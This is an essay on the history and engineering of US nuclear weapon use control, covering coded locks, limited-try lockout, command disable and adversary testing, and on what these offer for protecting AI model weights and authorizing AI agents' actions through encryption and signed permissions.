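# Limited-try lockout and command disable in nuclear weapons, and what they offer for locking AI systems

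## What nuclear use control is, and what it means to lock an AI system with a key

The United States requires that every nuclear weapon it builds always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook. The rule is difficult to meet because nearly anything that makes a weapon harder to fire without permission also adds a part that can fail, or a code that can be lost, when the order is genuine.

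Use control is the set of measures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay deliberate unauthorized use. The best-known device is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock in or on the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. American designers later limited the number of wrong entries on some of these locks and gave some weapons a way to destroy their own vital parts. Companies and governments that hold powerful AI systems now have a similar problem, because they need those systems to work only for the people entitled to use them. Cryptography can also lock AI systems, but it is harder to say how much of the nuclear experience carries over, because a bomb is a single heavy object and an AI model is a file.

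### Accidents, guards and locks

The "never" half of the rule covers several dangers. *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' notice about its documentary on the subject, lists accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malicious intent. Use control addresses only malicious intent.

Safety covers accidents and mistakes. The Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as an aircraft crash. Physical security uses guards, fences and sensors to keep people away from the weapon, and troops to recover it if those defenses fail. Use control aims to stop someone who already has physical access to the weapon, perhaps lawfully, from deliberately detonating it without authorization.

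Modern US weapons contain safety devices called stronglinks, which can be mistaken for locks that shut after a wrong code. A stronglink is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. It responds to one particular pattern of long and short pulses, and any other pattern makes it lock up in a safe state. Designers check that lightning and static electricity will not produce the pattern. The switch therefore only has to distinguish a deliberate human signal from electrical noise, whereas a PAL has to distinguish authorized people from unauthorized ones.

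The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order that covers the agency and contractors who design and build the weapons, separates safety from use control by motive. An unauthorized act is a safety matter if the person meant no harm, and a use control matter if the act was deliberate and malevolent. The methods used for each still overlap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) includes security and system safety rules among the ways of achieving use control, and the department's earlier *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes use control and safety as inseparable.

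The Department of Defense defines the "prevent" in "prevent or delay" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not happen. The Department of Energy tells its researchers to pursue technologies that would make unauthorized use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon, which suggests that not every existing weapon meets that standard. It seems safer to think of use control as giving somebody time to recover the weapon.

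The opposite failure is called denial of authorized use. The Energy Department defines it as any unauthorized act that would prevent the authorized use of a weapon, including acts that only make the weapon seem broken. This definition describes sabotage, but a lock can also shut out its rightful user by accident, when a code is lost or mistyped, and the commander still can't use the weapon. The department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires protection against unauthorized use and against denial of authorized use in the same sentence. It also requires the department's people to document the trade-off when a control that helps one aspect of a weapon's protection harms another.

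### The threats behind the first locks

The American locks began with weapons stationed among European allies. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. At one base he noticed German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear weapons. The German pilots more or less controlled the weapons, and a young American soldier stood guard. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, recounts their conversation as Agnew recalled it on film. Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The sentry was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

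On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered something better. National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying coded locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands or on their way there, whether American or allied forces held them. Kennedy based the decision on an attached memorandum of 29 May by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four objectives that a lock might serve:

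1. Guarding the weapons against a single deranged person ("an individual psychotic", in Wiesner's words).
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Stopping unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a period of high tension or in combat.
4. Making sure that nobody could use a weapon that an organized group or a foreign power had seized by force.

Wiesner ordered these objectives from technically easiest to hardest and did not rank them by importance. He thought existing measures already met the first at least partly. The lock then available was an electromechanical device that needed a preset number. He expected it to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter troops from using the weapons in their care without permission. He left the legal question outside his review. He thought the equipment of the time could not fully meet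 the fourth objective, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. He saw self-destruction as an answer to theft in particular.

Wiesner also recognised that a locked weapon would not work if the number failed to arrive from higher headquarters. He treated this as a problem of communication and management, which could be simple or very complex depending on how high in the chain of command the number was held. His fallback was to release the number to the American custodian in the field if necessary. That would make the weapon as ready to use as it had been before the lock was fitted, but control over it would be as weak as before. Kennedy chose the widest of the five proposed programmes, at an estimated cost of about $23 million, with installation due to finish in August 1964.

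American designers later developed three defenses against a person who should not be using a weapon. Limited-try lockout stops a coded lock from accepting entries after a set number of wrong ones. Command disable lets a person make a weapon inoperable without exploding it. Active protection senses unauthorized access and damages critical parts with no human action. Command disable works only if someone notices the danger in time and acts on it. The other two work without anyone overseeing them, so no one is there to notice when they are responding to a tired officer with the wrong code book rather than an intruder.

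### Weights, keys and signatures

A trained AI model consists of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model does useful work. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them and run the model on suitable hardware, so they are what a thief would want to steal, as the warhead is in a nuclear weapon.

Encryption scrambles a file with a secret number, called a key, so that no one can read the file without the key. A key is commonly 256 bits, or 32 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte. An owner can therefore control access to a terabyte of encrypted weights by controlling 32 bytes. Erasing every copy of the key, which engineers call zeroization, makes the encrypted weights permanently unreadable. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a readable copy exists somewhere inside the machine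 while the model runs.

Limiting wrong tries greatly strengthens a short code that a person enters, but adds almost nothing to a long random key that a machine stores. Early weapon locks took four digits, which allows 10,000 possibilities. Longer codes are safer, but Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable in battlefield conditions. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, which is too many to guess even without a limit on tries.

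Encryption protects a model's stored weights. To control what the model does while it is running, an owner can use digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message using a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A signed authorization is a permission that carries such a signature.

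Suppose a company lets an AI agent order supplies, but its payment service only moves money with a valid signature. The purchasing manager signs a message that permits one payment of up to $400 to a named supplier before Friday. The agent sends this message with its request, and the payment service checks the signature, payee, amount and date before paying. If the agent asks for $4,000, or a hijacker directs it to pay a different account, the service refuses because the signed message doesn't permit that payment.

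Pieces of this arrangement already exist. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines signed digital objects called mandates. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes them as capturing what a user has authorized an agent to do. An open checkout mandate records the user's constraints and goals before the agent chooses a purchase, and a closed one authorizes a specific, final purchase. A mandate by itself is evidence of permission. It works as a lock only if a service refuses to act without one, and the strength of the lock then depends on that service.

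The authorization also has to cover the whole instruction, so that nobody can reuse an approval for a different action. In *Nuclear Command and Control* Anderson gives a toy case in which a commander sends orders as three-digit numbers. An even number means "attack Russia", an odd number means "attack China", and a genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret values has a chance of about 1 in 337 of forging an order from nothing. Once the enemy has seen one real order, say 12, adding 337 gives 349, which passes the same test but is an order to attack the other country. This substitution works every time. The two officers share one secret, so this is an authentication code and not a signature, but a signature can have the same weakness.

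An ordinary computer is a poor place to keep the private key. A secure module is a protected chip or box that holds keys and uses them without revealing them. It takes in a request and returns a signature or a decrypted result. Bank cards and phones rely on similar technology, and Anderson traces much of the expertise behind it to the effort to stop people abusing stolen weapons and their control devices. For example, tests of one airborne control device showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived its protective detonation, so programmers rewrote its software to store each key as two components more than a millimetre apart.

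Wiesner's threats have fairly clear counterparts at an AI company: a disturbed or bribed employee, staff or partners who use a model beyond their authority, and outsiders who steal the weights. Signature checks help mainly against people who must work through the company's own systems. They don't stop a thief from running stolen weights on a machine that doesn't check signatures. To prevent that, the owner needs to encrypt the weights and keep the key where the thief can't get it.

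### How much weight the public record can bear

Official handbooks and directives are good evidence of what features exist and what officials intend by them, but poor evidence of how well the features work. The government publishes its numerical limits for accidental detonation, but the Department of Energy keeps the delay times it requires of use control equipment in a classified attachment. The department's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) describes two categories of classified information that cover most of what an engineer would want to know. Sigma 14 is information about how vulnerable the weapons are to unauthorized use or to denial of authorized use, and Sigma 15 is information about the design and function of the use control systems. The Department of Defense bars people with access to Sigma 14 from the two-person teams that may come near a weapon.

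Declassified papers contain some of the reasoning, but passages have been removed. In one released copy of the 1962 White House memorandum, rows of dots replace several lines directly before Wiesner's phrase "Despite the limitations of this equipment". The missing lines presumably described those limitations. Burr points out that the makers of the Sandia film also avoided topics they believed were secret.

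Outside writers have reconstructed a good deal from such fragments, but their work needs checking against the documents. Anderson, who assembled *Nuclear Command and Control* from public sources, writes that the Cuban missile crisis prompted Wiesner's investigation and Kennedy's order, but the crisis came in October 1962, months after both papers. He correctly places the fear of a crazed officer at the top of Wiesner's list, though Wiesner listed it as the easiest problem. The strongest claim he repeats from earlier literature is that a thief with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. Anderson presents this as the level of assurance the designers aimed for, and nobody outside the programme can test whether they achieved it.

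## How the locks went from one code to several codes with limited tries

The first coded locks on American nuclear weapons were mechanical combination locks, similar to the lock on a safe. Some interrupted an electrical circuit, and others kept people away from the arming controls. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, points out that these locks allowed unlimited attempts to guess the combination.

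In the early 1960s Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, began work on an electrical replacement. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history of the laboratory's work on safety and control, gives the PAL's original name as "prescribed action link". Successive types were given letters, and over the series the codes grew longer, a limit on wrong entries appeared partway through, and later locks accepted several different codes.

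The code lengths and limits below mostly come from *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) on Nuclear Weapon Archive, an independent reference site. Elliott is the source for which weapons carried Categories D and F around 2005.

| Type | Code length | Valid codes | Limit on wrong tries | Weapons that carried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits (accounts differ) | One | No | Demolition charges, some artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles |
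| Category A | Four digits (five in some accounts) | One | None reported | Pershing missile |
| Category B | Four digits | One | Later versions only | Bombs including the B43 and the first B61, and the Walleye glide bomb |
| Category C | Six digits | One | Yes | Unclear |
| Category D | Six digits | Six | Yes | Lance missile, W79 artillery shell, B61-2 and B61-5 bombs; around 2005, the B61-7, B61-11 and B83-1 bombs and W80 cruise missile warheads |
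| Category F | Twelve digits | Several | Yes | Around 2005, the B61-3, B61-4 and B61-10 bombs |

Some of the disagreements probably reflect changes over time. Combination locks seem to have gained digits so that two people could each hold part of the code. Many accounts leave out Category C, which may have been little more than a late Category B, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Survey of Weapon Development and Technology*, a set of slides for a week-long course, lists it separately on a timeline. Nuclear Weapon Archive's list has no Category E and ends at F.

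According to the same course, the standard aircraft controls gained Category B in June 1963. A crew could then operate the lock from the cockpit, whereas Category A required plugging a portable box into the weapon. Only later versions of Category B limited the number of tries, so the limit must have arrived some time after June 1963. Category D reached the aircraft controls in the mid-1970s.

New types of lock replaced old ones slowly. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, Stein and Feaver's 1987 history of the PAL, reported that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981, 17 years after Kennedy's programme was due to finish.

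The B61 bomb stayed in service so long that its versions show the whole progression. The first version had a single four-digit code, two later versions had six codes of six digits, and some of the versions in service around 2005 had twelve-digit codes. According to Elliott, the twelve-digit locks were on B61s meant for fighter-bombers, while those meant for the B-2 heavy bomber had Category D. In 1960 Agnew had been worried about fighter-bombers on allied bases, so it makes sense that they got the longer codes, although Elliott does not give this reason.

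Some coded controls fall outside these categories. The Department of Defense describes a Positive Enable System, which requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch, and a Code Enable System for weapons on strategic bombers. Both are part of the weapon system rather than the warhead. Elliott lists the PAL type of every ballistic missile warhead as unknown, and notes that the all-zeros code in the disputed story about Minuteman missiles would have had eight digits, which matches none of the lettered types.

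### Six codes in one lock

A Category D lock stores six separate six-digit codes, and any one of them permits arming. Sandia designed it for the warhead of the Lance, a short-range Army missile, but the lock also worked with the controls in aircraft cockpits.

The six codes let a commander release one group of weapons without releasing the rest. This is difficult with a single code. Suppose a command has 120 bombs and 80 artillery shells, spread over a northern and a southern region. If all 200 weapons share one code, a message that releases ten shells also gives its recipients the code to the other 190 weapons. If each weapon has its own code, the commander can be as selective as necessary, but releasing everything takes 200 codes. Giving each group its own code is a compromise, but if each weapon has only one code, it can belong to only one group, so the commander has to decide in advance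 whether to group the weapons by type or by region.

With six codes, each weapon can belong to six groups. The first code might be the same in all 200 weapons. The second might be common to all the shells, the third to all weapons in the north, and the fourth to a single unit. One six-digit number would then release the whole force, only the shells, or only the weapons in the north, depending on which code was sent. The message is equally short in each case, which helps when radio links are poor. This scheme is invented, since the actual groupings would reveal war plans.

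Once a code has been sent, everyone who received it can open any weapon in that group until someone changes the code. This is easier to fix on a lock with several codes, because a team can replace the exposed code and leave the other five alone.

Some descriptions of Category D also mention training codes, which produce a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking anything. Sandia National Laboratories' *Interim Development Report for the B61-6,8 Bombs* (1989) describes a separate practice box that imitated the lock. It held seven fixed codes and showed the trainee whether an entry was acceptable. When locks count wrong entries, practising on a separate box prevents a trainee's mistakes from locking a real weapon.

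### Unlocking, recoding and checking

The 1989 report covers two versions of the B61 then in development, both with Category D locks. It describes the equipment for managing the codes in unusual detail, although officials removed some passages before releasing it and the report refers readers elsewhere for more about use control.

While the lock was closed, nobody could prearm the bomb, the first step towards arming it. A crew could operate the lock through the bomb's connection to the aircraft or through a panel on the bomb. The lock sent a signal showing its state to the equipment outside. Designers mechanically linked the contacts that did the locking to the contacts that signalled the lock's state, so the indicator was unlikely to show "locked" on an unlocked bomb.

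A portable decoder locked and unlocked bombs, and could send a code to several Category D weapons at the same time. A portable recoder worked on one bomb at a time. It could replace the codes singly or all together, and always left the bomb locked afterward. It could also check the stored codes without changing whether the bomb was locked, and it displayed the status of the limited-try feature. A third box, the code verifier, could only check codes, so the team that confirmed them didn't have to carry equipment that could unlock the bomb or change its codes.

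Commanders most fear that a weapon will not unlock when a genuine order arrives. If someone records the wrong number during recoding, nothing seems wrong with the weapon until then. A check that leaves the lock closed lets people find the mistake in peacetime.

The recoder and the verifier both had covers over their code dials so that a team could work with split knowledge, meaning that each of two people knows only part of the code. One person sets some of the dials behind a cover, and the other sets the rest. This relies on neither person looking at the other's dials or telling the other their digits.

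A newer controller in the same report allowed what Sandia National Laboratories called a "no-knowledge" recode, in which the equipment handles the code and the operators never learn it. Sandia's course timeline places the first no-knowledge recoding at about the start of the 1980s. A portable memory module carried the encrypted codes between headquarters and the field. Headquarters could also use the module to retrieve a record of earlier access to weapons from the controller. Unlike the earlier controller, the new one could not unlock several weapons at once.

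### What a limit on tries is worth

The protection that these locks give against guessing depends on three numbers: how many codes are possible (N), how many of them the lock will accept (m), and how many tries it allows before it shuts (k). Somebody who knows nothing about the codes and tries k different ones succeeds with a probability of very nearly

k × m ÷ N.

This assumes that whoever set the codes chose them at random. The real value of k is not public, so the figures here use k = 5 as an illustration.

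For a late Category B lock, with one valid code of four digits, the chance of guessing a valid code is 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. For Category D, with six valid codes of six digits, it is 30 in 1,000,000, or about 1 in 33,000. Having six codes makes guessing six times easier, but the two extra digits make it a hundred times harder, so Category D is about 17 times harder to guess than Category B. The ability to release weapons in groups still makes Category D six times easier to guess than a Category C lock, which has one six-digit code and a chance of 1 in 200,000.

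Without a limit, someone with enough time can find a four-digit code by trying all 10,000 combinations. With the limit, the chance of success stays at 1 in 2,000 whether the person has an hour or a month. The limit matters far less for a twelve-digit code. If a Category F lock also accepts six codes (the public descriptions say only that it accepts several), someone entering one number every second would need about 4,500 years on average to reach a valid code, even without a limit.

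Limiting tries is more valuable against people who already know part of a code, and split knowledge deliberately gives each person part of it. Suppose each member of a two-person team knows three digits of a six-digit code. The other half has only 1,000 possibilities, so five tries give either member a 1 in 200 chance of guessing it, far better than an outsider's chance of guessing the whole code. The same five tries would give a 1 in 20 chance if the code had four digits, and 1 in 200,000 if it had twelve.

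So split knowledge is fairly weak without a limit on tries, at least with short codes. The figures also suggest a reason to prefer no-knowledge recoding, since an operator who knows none of the digits has to guess all of them.

### What happens after the last try

Public accounts conflict on what a weapon does when the tries run out. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the later version of Category B as having a "lockout until reset". For Categories C, D and F, it mentions only a lockout, without specifying whether anyone can undo it.

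Stein and Feaver gave a much harsher account of Categories D and F. They wrote that too many false codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, would permanently disable the weapon, which would then have to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly.

The difference matters a great deal to a commander, who loses some time, perhaps not much, if an authorized team can clear the lockout, but loses the weapon for the rest of the war if it has to go to a factory in the United States.

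Official descriptions support the milder version, but not decisively. A chart in Sandia's course labels the PAL "reversible" and disablement "irreversible". The Department of Defense likewise says that PALs delay unauthorized people, while command disablement and active protection disable critical parts. The released text of the B61 report describes command disable as a separate system with its own code, and does not connect it to wrong entries in the PAL. The limited-try display on the recoder is weaker evidence. It could be there because a team can reset the lock, or to warn people that they are close to losing the use of the weapon.

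However, Elliott notes that the PAL on the B83-1 bomb can destroy vital components, so at least one lock could do irreversible damage. He does not say that entering wrong codes would trigger this destruction.

Stein and Feaver say in a single sentence that wrong codes and attempted bypass have the same consequence. They may have been right about some weapons, but they may also have extended to wrong codes a penalty that designers intended for tampering, which is much less likely to be the work of an honest user. Most plausibly, the consequence of too many wrong codes varied between weapons, with early lockouts allowing a reset and some later ones possibly not. Without more of the record, it is unsafe to cite "too many wrong codes destroys the weapon" as a general fact about American PALs.

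### Two safety switches that make the opposite choice

The same B61 design contained two other devices that reject wrong signals, the stronglinks. These switches guard against accidents by responding only to a particular pattern of pulses. The public record is clearer about what happens after they receive a wrong signal.

The intent switch receives its pattern from the aircraft, as a sign that a human means to use the bomb. A wrong pattern locks the switch open, but a reset signal allows another try. The trajectory switch receives its pattern from inside the bomb after release, once sensors have detected the motion of a real drop. It allows only one try. After a wrong pattern, it locks mechanically and does not respond to further signals until someone unlocks it by hand while also applying the correct electrical reset signals. Some descriptions make this lockout sound permanent, and Elliott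 writes that such a switch permits no further attempts. Sandia National Laboratories' report makes clear that people can restore the switch, though not while the bomb is falling.

Designers wanted each switch to have less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by accident. If the two switches were independent, the chance of both closing by accident would be less than about 1 in a million, which is the government's limit for a nuclear detonation in an accident.

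The intent switch allows repeated tries, so it needs a longer pattern than a single-try switch to meet the same standard. It uses 47 long and short pulses, whereas Elliott gives 24 events as the usual length for single-try switches. Sandia calculated that a random signal with the right kind of pulses had a chance of about 6 in a billion of closing the intent switch on the first try, and about 1.6 in ten billion on each later one. It would take roughly 6 million tries for the total chance to reach the allowed 1 in 1,000. An electrical fault that produced a complete pattern every five seconds would make that many tries in about a year.

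The two switches therefore reach a similar level of safety, the trajectory switch with a short pattern and a strict limit on tries, and the intent switch with a long pattern and hardly any limit. The report does not explain the choice, but it fits how people use the bomb. A pilot may have to resend the intent signal after an ordinary fault. In one version of the design, for example, a power interruption of more than about seven seconds could erase the stored signal. If the intent switch allowed only one try, a brief electrical fault like this would leave the weapon useless. The trajectory signal comes after release, when no one can correct an error and a wrong signal is good evidence that something has gone badly wrong.

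The designers also used the single-try switch's lockout to respond to accidents. If the motion sensors closed or opened at the wrong moment, as they might in a crash, the bomb's signal generator would produce a wrong pattern and lock the switch. High heat would have the same result, because it would melt a component that stored part of the pattern.

None of these odds apply to an adversary, since a person who deliberately sent the correct pattern would succeed on the first try.

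### Codes that nobody sees

By the mid-1990s, the equipment for managing PAL codes had accumulated over 30 to 40 years. Different weapons and users needed different boxes, and the older ones were hard to maintain. Sandia started work on a replacement in 1995. According to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*, the laboratory redesigned the hardware and software from scratch so that one system could serve all users. The new Code Management System went into operation for American weapons in Europe on 30 November 2001.

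It had nine software products and five pieces of hardware. The field equipment fitted into a kit the size of a small suitcase, and Sandia and its manufacturing partner supplied enough for fifty kits. The central piece was a cryptographic processor that looked like a heavy, metal laptop. Sandia had delivered this part to Europe first, in 1997, partly because of concerns about how older equipment would handle the year 2000.

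The main security change was in recoding. With the older recoder, two people turned dials behind covers, and the secrecy of the codes depended on their discretion. The new system, together with a modification to the B61 bombs, encrypted the whole process, so the codes were never exposed, even to the people doing the recoding. The bomb had to change as well as the suitcase because end-to-end encryption only works if the lock itself can decrypt what it receives.

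Sandia Lab News reported that the team planned to replace the remaining equipment for all American military users, and for the agency that builds the weapons, by the end of 2003 or early 2004. It also reported that the software had about 160,000 lines of code, not counting comments. That is a lot of code for a system that has to work when it is needed, and a fault in it could keep out the rightful user just as losing the unlock code would.

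The same Sandia department was working on this problem at a lower level, inside the weapon. Sandia Lab News' *Labs develops its first custom processor, the Sandia Secure Processor* describes a chip whose first planned use was as part of the PAL system. It ran a restricted form of Java, which the engineers chose because it helps catch programmers' mistakes. The chip was small and slow by commercial standards, with about 40,000 logic elements. Because Sandia owned the whole design, engineers could examine it at any level of detail, and they hoped eventually to prove mathematically that it worked correctly.

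## How a weapon is disabled by command or when it senses tampering

A thief with tools and privacy can try to bypass a weapon's coded lock by taking the weapon apart. Taylor (1962), in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*, described this weakness after touring sites of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then built American nuclear weapons. Sandia was preparing a simple combination lock for Jupiter missiles in Europe. Taylor thought the lock was a feasible guard against deliberate misuse, but expected it to cause only a two- to four-hour delay for an intruder who could disassemble the warhead.

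That may be long enough if troops are already on their way. If they are not, the remaining option is to make the weapon unusable. American forces and designers developed several ways to do this. Writers often confuse them, partly because "disable" can refer to any of them, as well as to the lockout that follows too many wrong codes.

| Measure | What sets it off | What it damages | Whether anyone can repair the weapon |
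|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency destruction (1960s) | Troops fire explosive charges when capture looks imminent | The whole weapon, and probably its surroundings | No |
| Command disable | A person enters a code and works a control | Essential parts, without an explosion | Probably, but only at a weapons plant |
| Active protection | Sensors detect someone trying to reach critical parts | Those critical parts | At a weapons plant, or not at all (accounts differ) |
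| Limited-try lockout | Someone enters too many wrong codes | Nothing, in most accounts | A reset may be enough, though one account has the weapon going back to the plant |

### Explosive charges on the outside

Armies have long disabled guns they were about to lose so that the enemy could not use them. By 1961 the United States had a similar plan for its nuclear weapons, according to Stevens's history of Sandia's work. If an enemy was about to overrun a storage site, troops would detonate explosive charges attached to the outside of every weapon there. As a last resort, they would burn the weapons with liquid fuel. The Defense Department drafted a manual for the procedure that year.

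Emergency destruction works on weapons of any age because it needs no code and nothing built into the weapon. It could also stop an ally from using a weapon. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on Kennedy's orders, told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiter missiles there rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. Turkish forces controlled the missiles but not their warheads, and the missiles did not yet have PALs.

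The drawback is the damage to everything nearby. If the charges set off the ordinary high explosive in a nuclear weapon, the blast scatters plutonium even without a nuclear detonation. In 1960 a Los Alamos study identified a worse possibility, known as POPCORN, in which the explosion of one weapon could affect the weapons beside it if they were of certain designs. The National Security Archive (2022), the research group that obtained Stevens's history through a freedom of information request, explains that the name refers to the risk that one detonation might trigger others nearby. This might start with an accident or with emergency destruction, which involved blowing up a whole row of weapons on purpose.

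In 1964 the Army became concerned about destroying many weapons at once at its storage sites. Sandia offered to build a firing network that would set off the charges with delays between them. Nobody took up the offer, but Sandia still got as far as evaluating prototypes. The concern was still unresolved in 1975, when a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission warned that "there may be a problem".

On a tour of bases in Europe in the late 1960s, Stevens watched troops practise emergency destruction. Their efficiency impressed him, but on reflection he was alarmed by the collateral damage that a real event would cause. He later became a strong advocate of sending Sandia's managers to watch military operations.

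Officials also wanted a less conspicuous method. Troops had to fetch the charges from storage, place them on the weapons, string out detonating cord and clear their own side from the area, and anyone watching the site could have guessed what they were doing. In the mid-1960s Jack Howard, then the senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, asked the laboratories for a less visible method, and Sandia developed a self-contained device that troops could strap to a weapon. Some years later Carl Walske, who held the same post, asked for a system that would destroy selected critical components without detonating the high explosive, and the Defense Department evaluated one in the field. Command disable is based on a similar idea, which is to ruin a few essential parts and leave the rest of the weapon alone.

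### The idea of a weapon that protects itself

Wiesner had told Kennedy that protecting a seized weapon would take some form of self-destruction, but the programme Kennedy approved included only a modest form of it. Some bombs, short-range missiles and artillery shells needed a separate arming plug, and the plan in the White House papers was to store the plugs in self-destructing safes. A plug in a safe is much easier to destroy than a bomb, but this helps only while the plug is still in the safe.

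Wiesner recommended an aggressive research programme for the weapons themselves, which would include self-destruction. Kennedy committed the government to buying locks, and his order told the Atomic Energy Commission to examine urgently whether more advanced devices were feasible and desirable. Self-destruction appears only in Wiesner's attached memorandum. Stevens therefore overstated the order a little when he later wrote that it directed the laboratories to develop self-destruct mechanisms.

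The Livermore laboratory in California, which, like Los Alamos, designs the nuclear parts of weapons, had been working on the idea since 1961. That autumn the three weapons laboratories were finishing a joint report on safety, and Stevens was coordinating it for Sandia. He tried to remove a section by Marvin Gustavson of Livermore that argued for an extreme version of the PAL, which Stevens called a "hard-sell". Gustavson toned it down, then told Stevens that Livermore would not endorse the report if the section was reworded any further. The report kept one sentence of the section, which recommended that someone investigate ways to make nuclear weapons more tamper-resistant.

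Taylor compared the two laboratories' work in 1962. Sandia's device was limited but nearly ready. Livermore's concept was meant to deal with an ally seizing a weapon, a deranged person trying to fire one, the theft of a complete weapon, and a saboteur trying to fire a weapon or make it useless. Livermore's concept would take several years to perfect and needed a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time.

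Livermore's system could go into new weapons but not old ones. Taylor does not explain why, but the reason is probably physical. A lock has to interrupt an arming circuit, and engineers can often find room to add one. Protection against someone taking the weapon apart has to cover every route to the critical parts, which is hard to arrange once the weapon is built. Most of the weapons that worried Congress in 1960 were already in Europe, so the system could not have protected them.

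A weapon that ruins itself when disturbed works well against a thief who wants to explode it, but it helps a saboteur who only wants to put it out of action. Taylor did not discuss this conflict, but he noticed that the scientists at both laboratories were setting their own objectives. Nobody had told them how well the devices had to perform, which weapons they were for, or who in the chain of command would hold the code.

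By mid-1963 the Atomic Energy Commission had moved the work from Livermore to Sandia, where engineers called it the permissive arming and protection system. The system was meant to let the weapon arm when the right code arrived and to protect the weapon from anyone who tried to bypass the code. Gustavus Simmons, who led a Sandia group on the problem, described the general aim to Sandia Lab News as "separating the possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it".

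Sandia finished these development projects by about mid-1965, then set the technology aside because it had no customer. Stein and Feaver write that Livermore's approach had been shown to work by 1964, and that designers perfected it and built it into weapons with Category D and F locks. Category D did not reach aircraft until the mid-1970s, so about ten years passed between a successful demonstration and widespread use.

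### Engineers who tried to beat the design

Weapon engineers normally work to a specification. If a switch must close within a certain time at a certain temperature, they can test a few hundred switches and calculate how often one will fail. Sandia had no such specification for the protection system. According to Stevens, nobody had defined the threats or how the weapon should respond to them. He also thought it meaningless to give a probability of unauthorized use, as engineers do for accidents, because the risk depends on who the adversary is and what they know.

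Sandia tested its protections by having people play the adversary, which was officially called adversary simulation but which the engineers called blackhatting. A "whitehat" designed the protection, and a "blackhat" who had not designed it tried to defeat it through both analysis and experiment. They tested only the hardware, not the handling of codes or other procedures, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the codes were kept secure.

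An early test of the first electromechanical PAL showed that this kind of evidence can mislead. Sandia gave prototypes to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreakers, who spent about two weeks trying to find the code and failed. John Kane, a Sandia engineer, was not satisfied with this result, and after some experiments he found a way to discover the code.

If Sandia had stopped after two weeks, it would have had a favourable but wrong verdict from perhaps the best-qualified organisation in the country. Sandia regarded independence as essential to adversary testing. Yet the outsiders had found nothing, while Kane worked in the same division as Donald Wilkes, the switch's inventor. Stevens suggests that deep knowledge of the technology may have mattered more than independence. Wilkes later joined the blackhats and worked on ways to defeat the more advanced systems.

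When the protection system arrived in 1963, Sandia tried to have it tested by people who were both knowledgeable and independent. It set up a separate counter-effort division under Simmons and lent it Kane and an electronics specialist as tutors. Managers also worried that Sandia's own staff had specialised so heavily in nuclear weapons that they might overlook something, so Sandia hired two outside contractors, the Stanford Research Institute and a small local firm, Braddock, Dunn and McDonald, to attack the two leading candidate technologies between July 1963 and November 1965.

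The blackhat team disbanded when the project was shelved, but official testing continued. An order by the Department of Energy (2010) refers to a January 1981 agreement with the Department of Defense on procedures for assessing how effective use control is. The Department of Energy's order of August 2026 requires staff to assess protective measures periodically against existing and emerging threats, and to base audits on competent, independent reviews. The results of these assessments are closely held because a list of successful attacks would help an adversary.

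### Disabling a B61 by hand

The clearest public description of command disable is in Sandia National Laboratories' 1989 report on the B61. A person could disable the bomb from the aircraft or from a control panel behind a small door in the bomb's side. The released text sets out only one sequence, which matches the controls on the panel:

1. Set the correct three-digit disablement code on the code switches.
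2. Turn the function selector to "DI", for disable.
3. Pull out a T-shaped handle.

Pulling the handle mechanically starts a thermal battery, a single-use type that stays inert until heated. The battery then sends current to several "disablement loads" inside the central section of the bomb, which also holds the nuclear components. The loads are connected in parallel, each behind its own resistor, presumably so that a fault in one would not deprive the others of current. The released text does not identify the loads or describe their effect on the parts around them. The method is described there as nonviolent, so a crew could presumably use it without first evacuating the area, as explosive charges would require.

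The hand-started battery lets the crew disable the bomb without relying on the aircraft's electrical system or on equipment that may be in another building. This makes sense for an emergency, when the crew might have very little time and no other working equipment.

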